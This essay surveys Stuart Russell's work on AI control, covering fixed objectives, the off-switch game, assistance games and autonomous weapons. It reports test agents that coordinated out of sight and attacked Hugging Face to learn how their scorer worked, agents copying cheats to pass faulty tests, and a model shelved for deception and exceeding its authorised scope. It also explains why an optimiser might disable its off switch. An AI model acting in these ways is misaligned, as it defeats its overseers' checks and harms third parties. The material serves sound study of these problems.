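# Stuart Russell on AI risk and control, from Human Compatible to 2026

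## The warning about fixed objectives, 2014 to today

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist, born in Portsmouth in 1962, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook used at more than 1,500 universities. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. His book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* came out in October 2019. In it he presented to general readers an argument he had been making to other researchers since at least 2014, that the field of AI defines success wrongly and that its machines become more dangerous the better they meet that definition.

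Two years later the BBC chose him to give the Reith Lectures, its annual radio series. He was the first computer scientist to give them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). The four lectures were "The Biggest Event in Human History", "AI in warfare", "AI in the economy" and "AI: A Future for Humans". UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) lists 22 December 2021 as the broadcast date of the last lecture, which was about human control of increasingly capable systems.

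Zoë Corbyn is a freelance science journalist who writes regularly for the Guardian and the Observer, according to Live Forever Club's *Zoe Corbyn*. Searches for an interview of Russell by Corbyn found no text, title or date, and nothing here comes from one. Another journalist, Ian Sample, spoke with Russell for the Guardian's podcast in *Stuart Russell on why now is the time to start thinking* (2019).

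### The standard model and King Midas

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the standard model. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to an old account of rational action, in which a person takes an end as given and looks for the best means to it. Early AI researchers applied this account to machines. A designer supplies an objective, and the machine finds actions that achieve it. For example, a route planner gets a goal and a quantity to minimise, and a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a reward to maximise. Russell calls the model "a mistake", despite its achievements, because an approach that makes sense for a person pursuing their own ends does not carry over to a machine pursuing ends that somebody else has tried to write down.

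Russell often explains the problem with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and starved when his food did. A machine with a fixed objective treats it as complete and certain, so it gives no weight to anything the designer left out. Russell stated the idea more precisely in a 2014 comment on Edge.org. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others "to extreme values", and one of those variables may be something people care about. The philosopher Sven Neth quotes the passage in *Against Proxy Optimization* and gives an example small enough to work through by hand.

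Let *x* be the amount of happiness in the world and *y* the amount of beauty, and let the true value of the world be *x* + *y*. Resources are limited so that 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and each further unit of either quantity uses twice as many resources as the one before. Neither quantity can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the designer tells the machine to maximise happiness alone. Both quantities start at 3. The machine uses up the spare resources, and after that it can raise *x* only by cutting *y*. The intermediate rows follow from the same constraint.

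| Happiness (what the machine maximises) | Beauty (left out) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the machine does some good. By the last step it gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness, and its own score still rises. The best world within the limits has 3.32 units of each, for a total of 6.64.

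In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, two researchers at Russell's centre, worked out the conditions under which this problem arises. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes fewer than *L* of them. More of each attribute is better but uses more resources, and each attribute has a minimum level. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

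That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be tolerable. The proof requires two more conditions to guarantee serious harm. First, the set of worlds that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Steadily diminishing returns, with a few technical assumptions, are enough to ensure this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a floor low enough that things become terrible before the attribute reaches it. Under these conditions, for any level of value, however low, there is some floor that lets optimisation end below that level. This holds whichever attributes the designer left out and whichever algorithm the robot runs.

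Neth thinks these conditions include cases where the machine does no harm and exclude cases where it does. If the example starts at 2 and 2 instead, the machine ends at the same corner, but the total rises from 4 to 4.25 because the floor at zero limits the loss. Compactness also excludes any scale of value with a worst possible point, although a fixed objective can clearly do harm when value is measured that way. Neth's weaker and more plausible condition is that some omitted quantity is above its floor today, and any attainable world with that quantity at its floor would be worse than today's. If that holds, a machine that fully optimises its objective leaves people worse off than if they had never switched it on. This is a long-run result and gives no estimate of how soon the harm comes.

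The argument also assumes that the machine optimises its objective as far as it can. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions Russell's 2014 sentence because, if the variables in the objective need only take ordinary values, the machine may have no reason to push the others to unusual ones.

A designer can also get an objective wrong by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) illustrates this with a toy world in which reaching the real goal gives the agent a large reward *M*, after which it spends a very long time in a state with little reward. If the designer also gives a reward of *M*/20 for standing at the halfway point, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there forever. A slight error in the reward is therefore enough to keep the agent from ever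 reaching the real goal.

### The off switch, and LeCun's objection

In his 2014 comment, Russell also warned that a capable enough system will act to keep itself running and to gather resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Suppose a task is worth 10 points when finished, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone switches the machine off before then. Its expected score is 8. If it can disable the switch by giving up 0.1 points, its expected score rises to 9.9. The objective doesn't include what people lose when they can no longer stop the machine, so that loss doesn't lower the score. The same holds for almost any task that takes time, provided that the machine can reach the switch and plans far enough ahead to see the advantage.

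Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, disputed this in a public exchange with Russell in 2019. He argued that people have a drive to survive because evolution gave them one, and that engineers do not need to build one into a machine. Russell replied that a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee would have no survival instinct, but that its best plan would still include disabling anyone who might switch it off. LeCun answered that designers would add terms to the objective to prevent such behavior.

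Russell seems right on the narrow point, since the sum above contains no drive. But his robot is a perfect planner with a single item in its objective, and LeCun was talking about what competent engineers would build. They disagree about whether mistakes will show up while they are still small enough to fix. LeCun expects engineers to find and correct problems, as they do in other fields. Russell wants the theory worked out first, because a machine that protects its objective also resists correction.

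Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof partly supports each side. They show that a person who keeps revising a robot's objective can make steady gains, even though every version is incomplete. The proof assumes that the robot wastes nothing, that the person knows which attributes matter most at each moment, and that the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The robot must also leave people able to make the revisions. Russell's remedy, machines that are uncertain about what people want, is meant to secure that last condition.

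### Do social media algorithms make people more predictable?

Russell's main real-world example is the software that decides what people see on social media, which platforms typically set to maximise clicks. In *Human Compatible*, he says a better way to get clicks than showing people what they like is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". He argues that people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm gets more clicks by making people extreme. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing* quotes his claim about changing preferences and asks for evidence.

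Experiments can test whether feeds change opinions at all, and for some years the answer looked like no. Researchers working with Meta during the 2020 US election turned off Facebook's algorithm for some users and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes, according to Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right?* In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that switched some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one and others the opposite way.

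Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative policy priorities and led them to follow conservative activist accounts. Gauthier and colleagues explain that switching it off had very little effect because users kept following the accounts they had picked up. This may explain the earlier null result. The effects on opinion were small, about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations after seven weeks, according to figures a co-author gave to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*. Party identification did not change. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such a deep loyalty may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

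Other researchers have replaced the ranking rule instead of switching it off. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025)

One paper combines a mathematical model with two controlled experiments, the second of which found that personalisation and rewards for engagement together raise polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. A study on Bluesky gave 2,000 American partisans one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed ranked posts by engagement, and the more diverse alternatives cut exposure to toxic content without spoiling people's enjoyment, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*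 (2026) tested five alternative rankers against the platforms' own on 9,386 users. Three of the ten preregistered outcomes changed: polarisation, positive experiences and active time on the platform.

Ranking for engagement does affect things that the objective leaves out. The X study comes close to Russell's picture in one respect, because the algorithm had a lasting effect on what users chose to follow. But none of these results shows that users became more predictable, or that an algorithm had learned to make them so. X's algorithm moved people in one political direction, whereas Russell's mechanism would push each person towards the nearer extreme. And if a platform can lower polarisation without reducing engagement, polarisation cannot contribute much to engagement. A ranker that only predicts the next click could cause all the side effects in these studies without optimising for users'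 later behaviour. The example is therefore decent evidence for the Midas problem, but only weak evidence that algorithms change people in order to meet their objectives.

### Common sense, and goals that nobody wrote down

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed *Human Compatible* for Nature in 2019 and doubted that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. He also objected to one of Russell's thought experiments, in which a machine ordered to deacidify the oceans asphyxiates humanity in the process. Leslie saw no intelligence in such a machine, since anything clever enough to re-engineer the oceans would surely know that nobody wanted this outcome.

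The machine probably would know what people meant. But Russell defines intelligence as skill at achieving objectives, whatever they are, so a machine may understand what people meant and have no reason to act on it. Still, Leslie's complaint has more force for language models than for the machines Russell had in mind in 2019, because a language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, common sense included, and nobody writes its goals down. Developers do use fixed objectives in training, first to predict text and later to earn approval from human raters or automatic checks, but the finished model pursues whatever that training happened to produce.

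Russell took this up in a May 2023 interview with CNN (2023), arguing that training a system to imitate people may instil human-like goals in it. This changed his argument. A year earlier, in *If We Succeed*, he had written that the dangerous objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted". Goals that a model picks up by imitation are not inserted in that way, and stating the objective more carefully would not obviously keep them out. Two findings from 2026 bear on which version of the argument better describes current systems.

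In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that an error in the test set had made impossible. They already had a way to produce the answers the test demanded, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got them, although METR's understanding is that no such check existed. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

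The agents' objective was a passing score, and it left out the security of another company. Their written reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, which answers Leslie fairly directly, since they had common sense and it did not stop them. Some agents, however, risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group. This fits Russell's model badly, because a machine that cared only about its own score would not do that.

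A single incident cannot show how often such incidents happen or what in training caused this one. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal prototype model not intended for release. METR's investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, examined mostly one week of events, and had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

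Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on what causes reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test without doing the intended task. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating in a way its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. When a reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still went on to cheat.

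Vaid kept the models the same and changed only what the agents saw, so that change must explain the difference. This is hard to square with a fixed objective, because a machine whose settled goal was to pass the test would have cheated alone as well, at least if it could find the method. Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. This is closer to Russell's 2023 remark about imitation than to the story of King Midas. A simpler explanation is that the teammate's code showed the agents how to cheat. The two explanations may both be true, since most agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

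The results do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of flaw. Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so good conduct in this setting may not carry over to others.

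## Machines uncertain about what people want, 2016 to today

Russell's remedy for the fixed objective is to build machines that are unsure what the objective is. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article about Russell, traces the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on the Paris Metro on his way to a choir rehearsal. It struck him that AI should support moments like that one, which nobody could write down as a goal.

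*Human Compatible* turned the idea into three principles, which Russell restated on a podcast, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its evidence about them.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person cares about in how the future goes. He regards the second principle as key, because a machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to ask questions. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, he imagines a machine fetching coffee in an expensive Paris hotel, where a cup costs €13. If the machine does not know how much the person minds paying, it does better to come back and ask. The principles already give it a reason to ask, so no programmer has to add a rule for that.

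### The assistance game

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues had worked out the mathematics before the book appeared, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines a game with two players, a human and a robot, which later papers call an assistance game. The game has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. Its reward function depends on the state, both players' actions and a parameter *θ*, which stands for the human's preferences.

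The game starts with a random draw of *θ* from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. On each turn, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward, which is the human's. In this game, a robot that watches people drink coffee in the morning learns that bringing them coffee earns a reward, whereas a robot that simply copied their tastes would learn to want coffee for itself.

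The shared payoff also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example from the paper, a paperclip is worth *θ* to the human and a staple 1 − *θ*. The human makes two items, in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose *θ* is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behaviour infers that *θ* is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead gives up 0.04 points by making one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

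So watching people's ordinary behavior is a poor way to learn what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose, for example, that a coffee drinker always walks to the kitchen, while someone who only wants to stretch their legs picks the kitchen half the time and the garden half the time. A machine that starts with even odds and sees one walk to the kitchen can be only two-thirds sure that the person is the coffee drinker, however rational that person is. In the paper's solution, the person chooses actions to teach the machine what they want, and the machine interprets those actions as teaching.

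### Why an uncertain machine leaves its off switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a small assistance game about when a robot gains by letting a person stop it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, for instance by disabling the switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce what it plans to do and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth *u* to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The person knows *u*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

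A robot that doesn't wait should act if the average value of *u* is positive and switch itself off if it is negative. This yields max(E[*u*], 0), where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the robot waits and the person judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when *u* is positive, which yields E[max(*u*, 0)]. This is never less than the first amount, because max(*u*, 0) is always at least *u* and at least 0, so its average is at least E[*u*] and at least 0. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

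Suppose the robot thinks *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere from −40 to 60. Acting at once yields 10 on average. If the robot waits, *u* has a 0.6 chance of being positive and averages 30 when it is, so waiting yields 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. The extra 8 points come from the harmful actions that the person prevents.

But people make mistakes, so suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *p*, whatever the stakes. A person who always chose wrongly would block every good action and allow every bad one, which yields 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting therefore yields 18(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 18 − 26*p*, which is better than acting at once only if *p* is below about 0.31.

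The robot's tolerance for human error shrinks as its beliefs narrow. In every row of this table the action is worth 10 on average.

| Values of *u* the robot thinks possible | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.31 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 0.20 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.3 | 0.10 |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

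A robot that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, and it does worse on average by waiting if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right to ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

Their own model of error is more optimistic about people and assumes they seldom get important decisions wrong. If the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², its gain from waiting is *σ*² times a measure of how strongly the person's permission depends on *u*, minus |*μ*| times the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if something random, such as lightning, operated the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)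 extends the analysis to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Making a robot as unsure as possible, as the formula might suggest, would leave it of little use to people, because it would ignore good evidence about what they want. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess doubt reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

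### Does the deference last?

The robot waits because the person knows something it does not. It seems to follow that a robot that has learned enough will stop waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites this objection as the "problem of fully updated deference". The original off-switch paper concedes part of it. In that paper's model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

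Russell answered the objection in a 2020 Mindscape interview, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. He argued that a machine that starts with a broad enough range of possibilities and updates its beliefs properly will become nearly certain only as its beliefs get close to the truth. People wouldn't much mind that such a machine had stopped asking what they wanted, because it would be like Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's fictional butler, who knows what his employer wants before his employer does.

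He also thinks that no machine will get that far, and that the uncertainty is therefore permanent in practice. Nobody knows what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has tried changing it. Russell had never tasted durian, a foul-smelling fruit that some people love and others can't stand, so he didn't know whether he would like it. A school leaver choosing between coal mining and librarianship may be similarly unsure which they would prefer.

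This argument is persuasive about the uncertainty but less so about the deference. Waiting helps only if the person knows more than the machine, and in Russell's examples the person doesn't know either. If the person's verdict is no better than a coin toss, *p* is 0.5, and in the worked example waiting yields 5 while acting at once yields 10. A machine may therefore have the least reason to ask permission when doubts last longest. It does have a reason to start small and watch how people react, since one bite of durian would show both the person and the machine whether the person likes it. Starting small doesn't help when the first step is irreversible.

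### Mistakes in the machine's model

The guarantee also depends on the machine's starting beliefs being sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer gets a sign wrong. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the machine's code has 2 + 52*θ* instead. A machine with this fault values the risky action at 2 or 54, and takes it no matter what the human orders.

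The fault and the bad value of *θ* coincide 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 points lowers the average result by 2.5 points. No other case can gain more than 2 points, so people would be better off without the machine even if everything else went perfectly. Carey adds a shutdown button, but the faulty machine ignores it because it treats an order to shut down only as evidence about *θ*, and its faulty calculations don't favor stopping for either value of *θ*.

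Hard-wiring the shutdown command helps, because the human can then order the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys, for an expected result of 0.9. Even this fails if the machine bypasses the point at which the human can give the order. Carey advises relying for shutdown on one small module that engineers can verify, because checking everything a machine believes about human values is much harder. An overly narrow prior does the same damage as the wrong sign. If the machine starts out assigning zero probability to an action being harmful, no protest will raise that probability.

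Russell grants in the Mindscape interview that covering every possible structure of human preferences is "a tall order". His research aims at systems that people can check. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* he contrasts black-box deep learning with "well-founded" AI, meaning AI whose knowledge, aims and future behaviour people can understand rigorously. Carey still seems right that the switch should not depend on the rest of the machine working correctly, because people need it most when something else in the machine has gone wrong. Engineers could combine a hard-wired switch with a machine uncertain enough not to look for a way around it.

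### Inconsistent, changeable and numerous people

Someone who prefers sausage pizza to plain, plain to pineapple and pineapple to sausage won't be content with any pizza. Russell accepts that no machine can satisfy such preferences, though it can at least keep the person from starving by providing some pizza. Behaviour is misleading evidence even when preferences are consistent. The Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that took this at face value would conclude that he wanted to lose. The machine needs a theory of how people fall short of their own aims, and that theory may be wrong.

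Russell worries more about changing preferences. He doesn't know whether a machine should serve a person's present preferences or their future ones. He also doesn't know how to stop it from changing people to make them easier to satisfy, which he accuses social media algorithms of doing. The 2016 definition of the game doesn't answer either question, because it holds *θ* constant.

Russell told Aventine that a machine that served only its owner might rob other people's bank accounts whenever it could do so undetected. A machine therefore has to weigh everyone's interests, and moral philosophers have argued for thousands of years about how to do that. Russell thinks a machine could keep a separate model of each person's preferences, and notes that Facebook already has profiles of a couple of billion people. These models would help the machine learn what people want, but not resolve conflicts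 between them. If an action is worth 30 to one person and −40 to another, the off-switch theorem does not determine which of them should control the switch.

### From tiny worlds to Minecraft

Russell said in 2020 that he had built such machines "in tiny little worlds". In one of them, a simulated human led a simulated robot around a grid and showed it a pit to avoid. Much of the difficulty was computational. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues reduced the computation needed to solve such human-robot games by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. But for years researchers still worked with fewer than 20 possible goals.

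In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein, Russell and colleagues used the building game Minecraft for a task with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose one for each mistake.

A standard trial-and-error algorithm failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by preventing the human from building, so that it could do the work itself.

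Their algorithm separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure then uses those predictions to compare possible moves. It is adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at superhuman level. Training also required a simulated human, which the researchers built by combining a planning method with recordings of five people in 18 building sessions.

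They compared the result with two assistants trained by imitation, one on simulated people building alone and the other also on an expert helper. These are the averages with the simulated human:

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Imitates people building | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
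| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the assistance-game assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the one that imitated an expert and 4.0 for the human expert. They also liked that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant would remove others that were wrong in the same way. This illustrates the third principle. The study is good evidence that assistance games can produce useful assistants, but it does not test whether those assistants are safe, because nothing in the game gave the assistant a motive to resist correction.

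### How this differs from training on ratings

Chatbot developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers that they rate highly. Laidlaw and colleagues object that raters can be fooled, so the method can reward deception, and that rating one answer at a time discourages a model from asking what the user meant. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the person's actual goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person. Laidlaw and colleagues did not run RLHF in Minecraft, where a rater would struggle to say whether a single step to the left was helpful. The assistant that imitated an expert stands in for the stage of chatbot training before RLHF.

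For language models, they suggest having one model play a user with a task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. Because the judge would know the task, an assistant could not get a high score merely by convincing the user. But the judge's verdict is also only a measure of success, so an assistant could still try to exploit the judge. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were trying to find out how a scorer worked.

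*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes up the simulated-user part of this plan. It recasts the assistance game as a conversation in which an assistant built on a language model works out whether a clarifying question is worth asking. A second language model plays the user. The assistant's model of the user differs by design from this simulated user, because no real assistant has a perfect model of its user.

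Computation also limits what any such assistant can guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, another paper Russell co-wrote, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a human and an assistant who play many rounds, in which only the human can see the state of the world. In the long run, their algorithms earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable in the worst case, though a particular task may be much easier.

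### The scrapped model and the word "alignment"

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

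In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell said of the decision, "I think it's about time." InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) gives a fuller account of the interview, in which he also called for certification of models before release. Russell said he first used the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want and help them get it, which he considers unattainable. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat alignment as something developers do once before leaving the system to run by itself.

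Russell's proposal never required perfect alignment. In the off-switch game, a machine that is certain what people want gains nothing by letting them stop it. If developers aim for perfect knowledge and narrowly miss, they may get a machine that is certain, slightly wrong and resists correction. An assistance game assumes that the machine's knowledge is incomplete and has it keep learning while it works, so alignment is never finished.

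Russell has given up the word "alignment" more than the idea behind it. In 2016 he and his colleagues introduced the assistance game as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". The faults that OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra even fit his argument, since a machine unsure of what its users want has a reason to check with them before exceeding its instructions, provided it considers it possible that they would object.

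## Autonomous weapons, from the 2017 film to the treaty talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. Russell's case against such weapons differs from the rest of his argument because it doesn't depend on the machine having the wrong objective or being smarter than people. The weapon may do exactly what its owner wants. *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), a Breaking Defense article written after an interview with him, describes the danger as "robots in the hands of the wrong human".

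The software doesn't have to be very good either. In *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a hearing of the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, Russell says that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s of reliability", or about one failure in 100 million, while a weapon needs at most one nine, or 90%. He also says that colleagues who work on drones had told him they could build, as a class project, a machine that enters a building, finds a particular person and kills them.

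### How cheap drones become weapons of mass destruction

If every drone needs a pilot, a group can attack only as fast as its pilots can fly. Russell argues that without pilots, one person or a small group can launch as many weapons as they can afford. The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) compares autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers, and practically a whole state to support them, but a few people are enough to buy and program a million autonomous weapons.

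Suppose ten people have £3 million, a drone costs £300, and one attack in five kills somebody. They could buy 10,000 drones. If each flight takes 20 minutes, ten pilots would have to fly day and night for two weeks to use them all, and the police would probably find them before they finished. Autonomous drones need no pilots, so the group could launch them all at once. Russell told the Lords that the price might fall as low as that of a landmine, about £6, so the last row uses his figure. The other numbers are invented.

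| Type of drone | Launched at once | Deaths if 1 in 5 kills | Deaths if 1 in 1,000 kills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, £300 | 10 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Autonomous, £300 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Autonomous, £6 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 500 |

The £6 figure looks too low, since a landmine doesn't have to fly or recognise anyone. Someone would also have to charge, arm and transport half a million drones. Size was another obstacle in 2022, when fully autonomous drones had to be about 50 cm across to carry enough computing and battery power, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*. Special-purpose chips could shrink them to a few centimetres, and a million of those would fit in a shipping container.

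Russell thinks such weapons would be more useful to a killer than nuclear ones, because the attacker could choose victims by ethnicity, gender or age and would leave no radioactive wasteland. He compares them to biological weapons. Biologists warned President Johnson that a successful American programme would produce cheap weapons of mass destruction that others would probably use against the United States.

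### *Slaughterbots* and the Reith Lecture

Russell became involved in the subject in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch wrote to ask him to support a campaign against killer robots. Russell (2022) recalls that the letter focused on robots' mistakes and lack of compassion, and included a hypothetical example of a robot attacking children holding toy guns. From about 2015, he and other AI researchers objected mainly to the scale on which such weapons could kill.

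The film *Slaughterbots* brought that objection to people who were unlikely to read an open letter. Russell released it in November 2017 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology. In it, an executive demonstrates palm-sized drones that recognise a face, fly at it and set off a small explosive charge. He boasts that $25 million would buy enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. Russell appears at the end and warns that the technology already exists.

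According to Cussins (2017), in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*, Russell presented the film in Geneva during a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons. The film had more than two million views within weeks. Russell later told Breaking Defense that the Swiss had made some of these drones and found that they worked. In the narrower experiment that a Swiss government drone centre described in 2018, researchers set off a 3-gram charge against a model of a head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive, but this did not show that a swarm of such drones would work.

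Russell gave his second Reith Lecture, "AI in warfare", in Manchester on 3 November 2021, and the BBC broadcast it on 8 December. He called for urgent action to prevent the development and deployment of autonomous weapons, according to the International Bar Association's *Autonomous weapons*, and he cited a drone already used in Libya. He was not attacking defence research in general, and argued in the lecture, as he later reminded the Lords, that people whose taxes pay someone to die in their defence can hardly claim the moral high ground by refusing to help protect that person.

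In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Scott objects that the BBC gave a campaigner a platform. By his count, Russell spoke for 74% of the programme, while a senior officer from the Ministry of Defence and a scientist from its research laboratory had less than two minutes each. Scott expects Western armies to use AI mainly for supplies and for processing information, and he calls it naive to stop research when adversaries will not.

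Scott is probably right about where most military AI will go, but a small share of it could still be dangerous. When he calls Russell naive, he misses Russell's position, which is that everyone should accept the same treaty. Russell told the Lords that Britain's policy looked like "military suicide", because the government said it would never use autonomous weapons but opposed a treaty to stop its enemies from using them.

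### What the ban would cover

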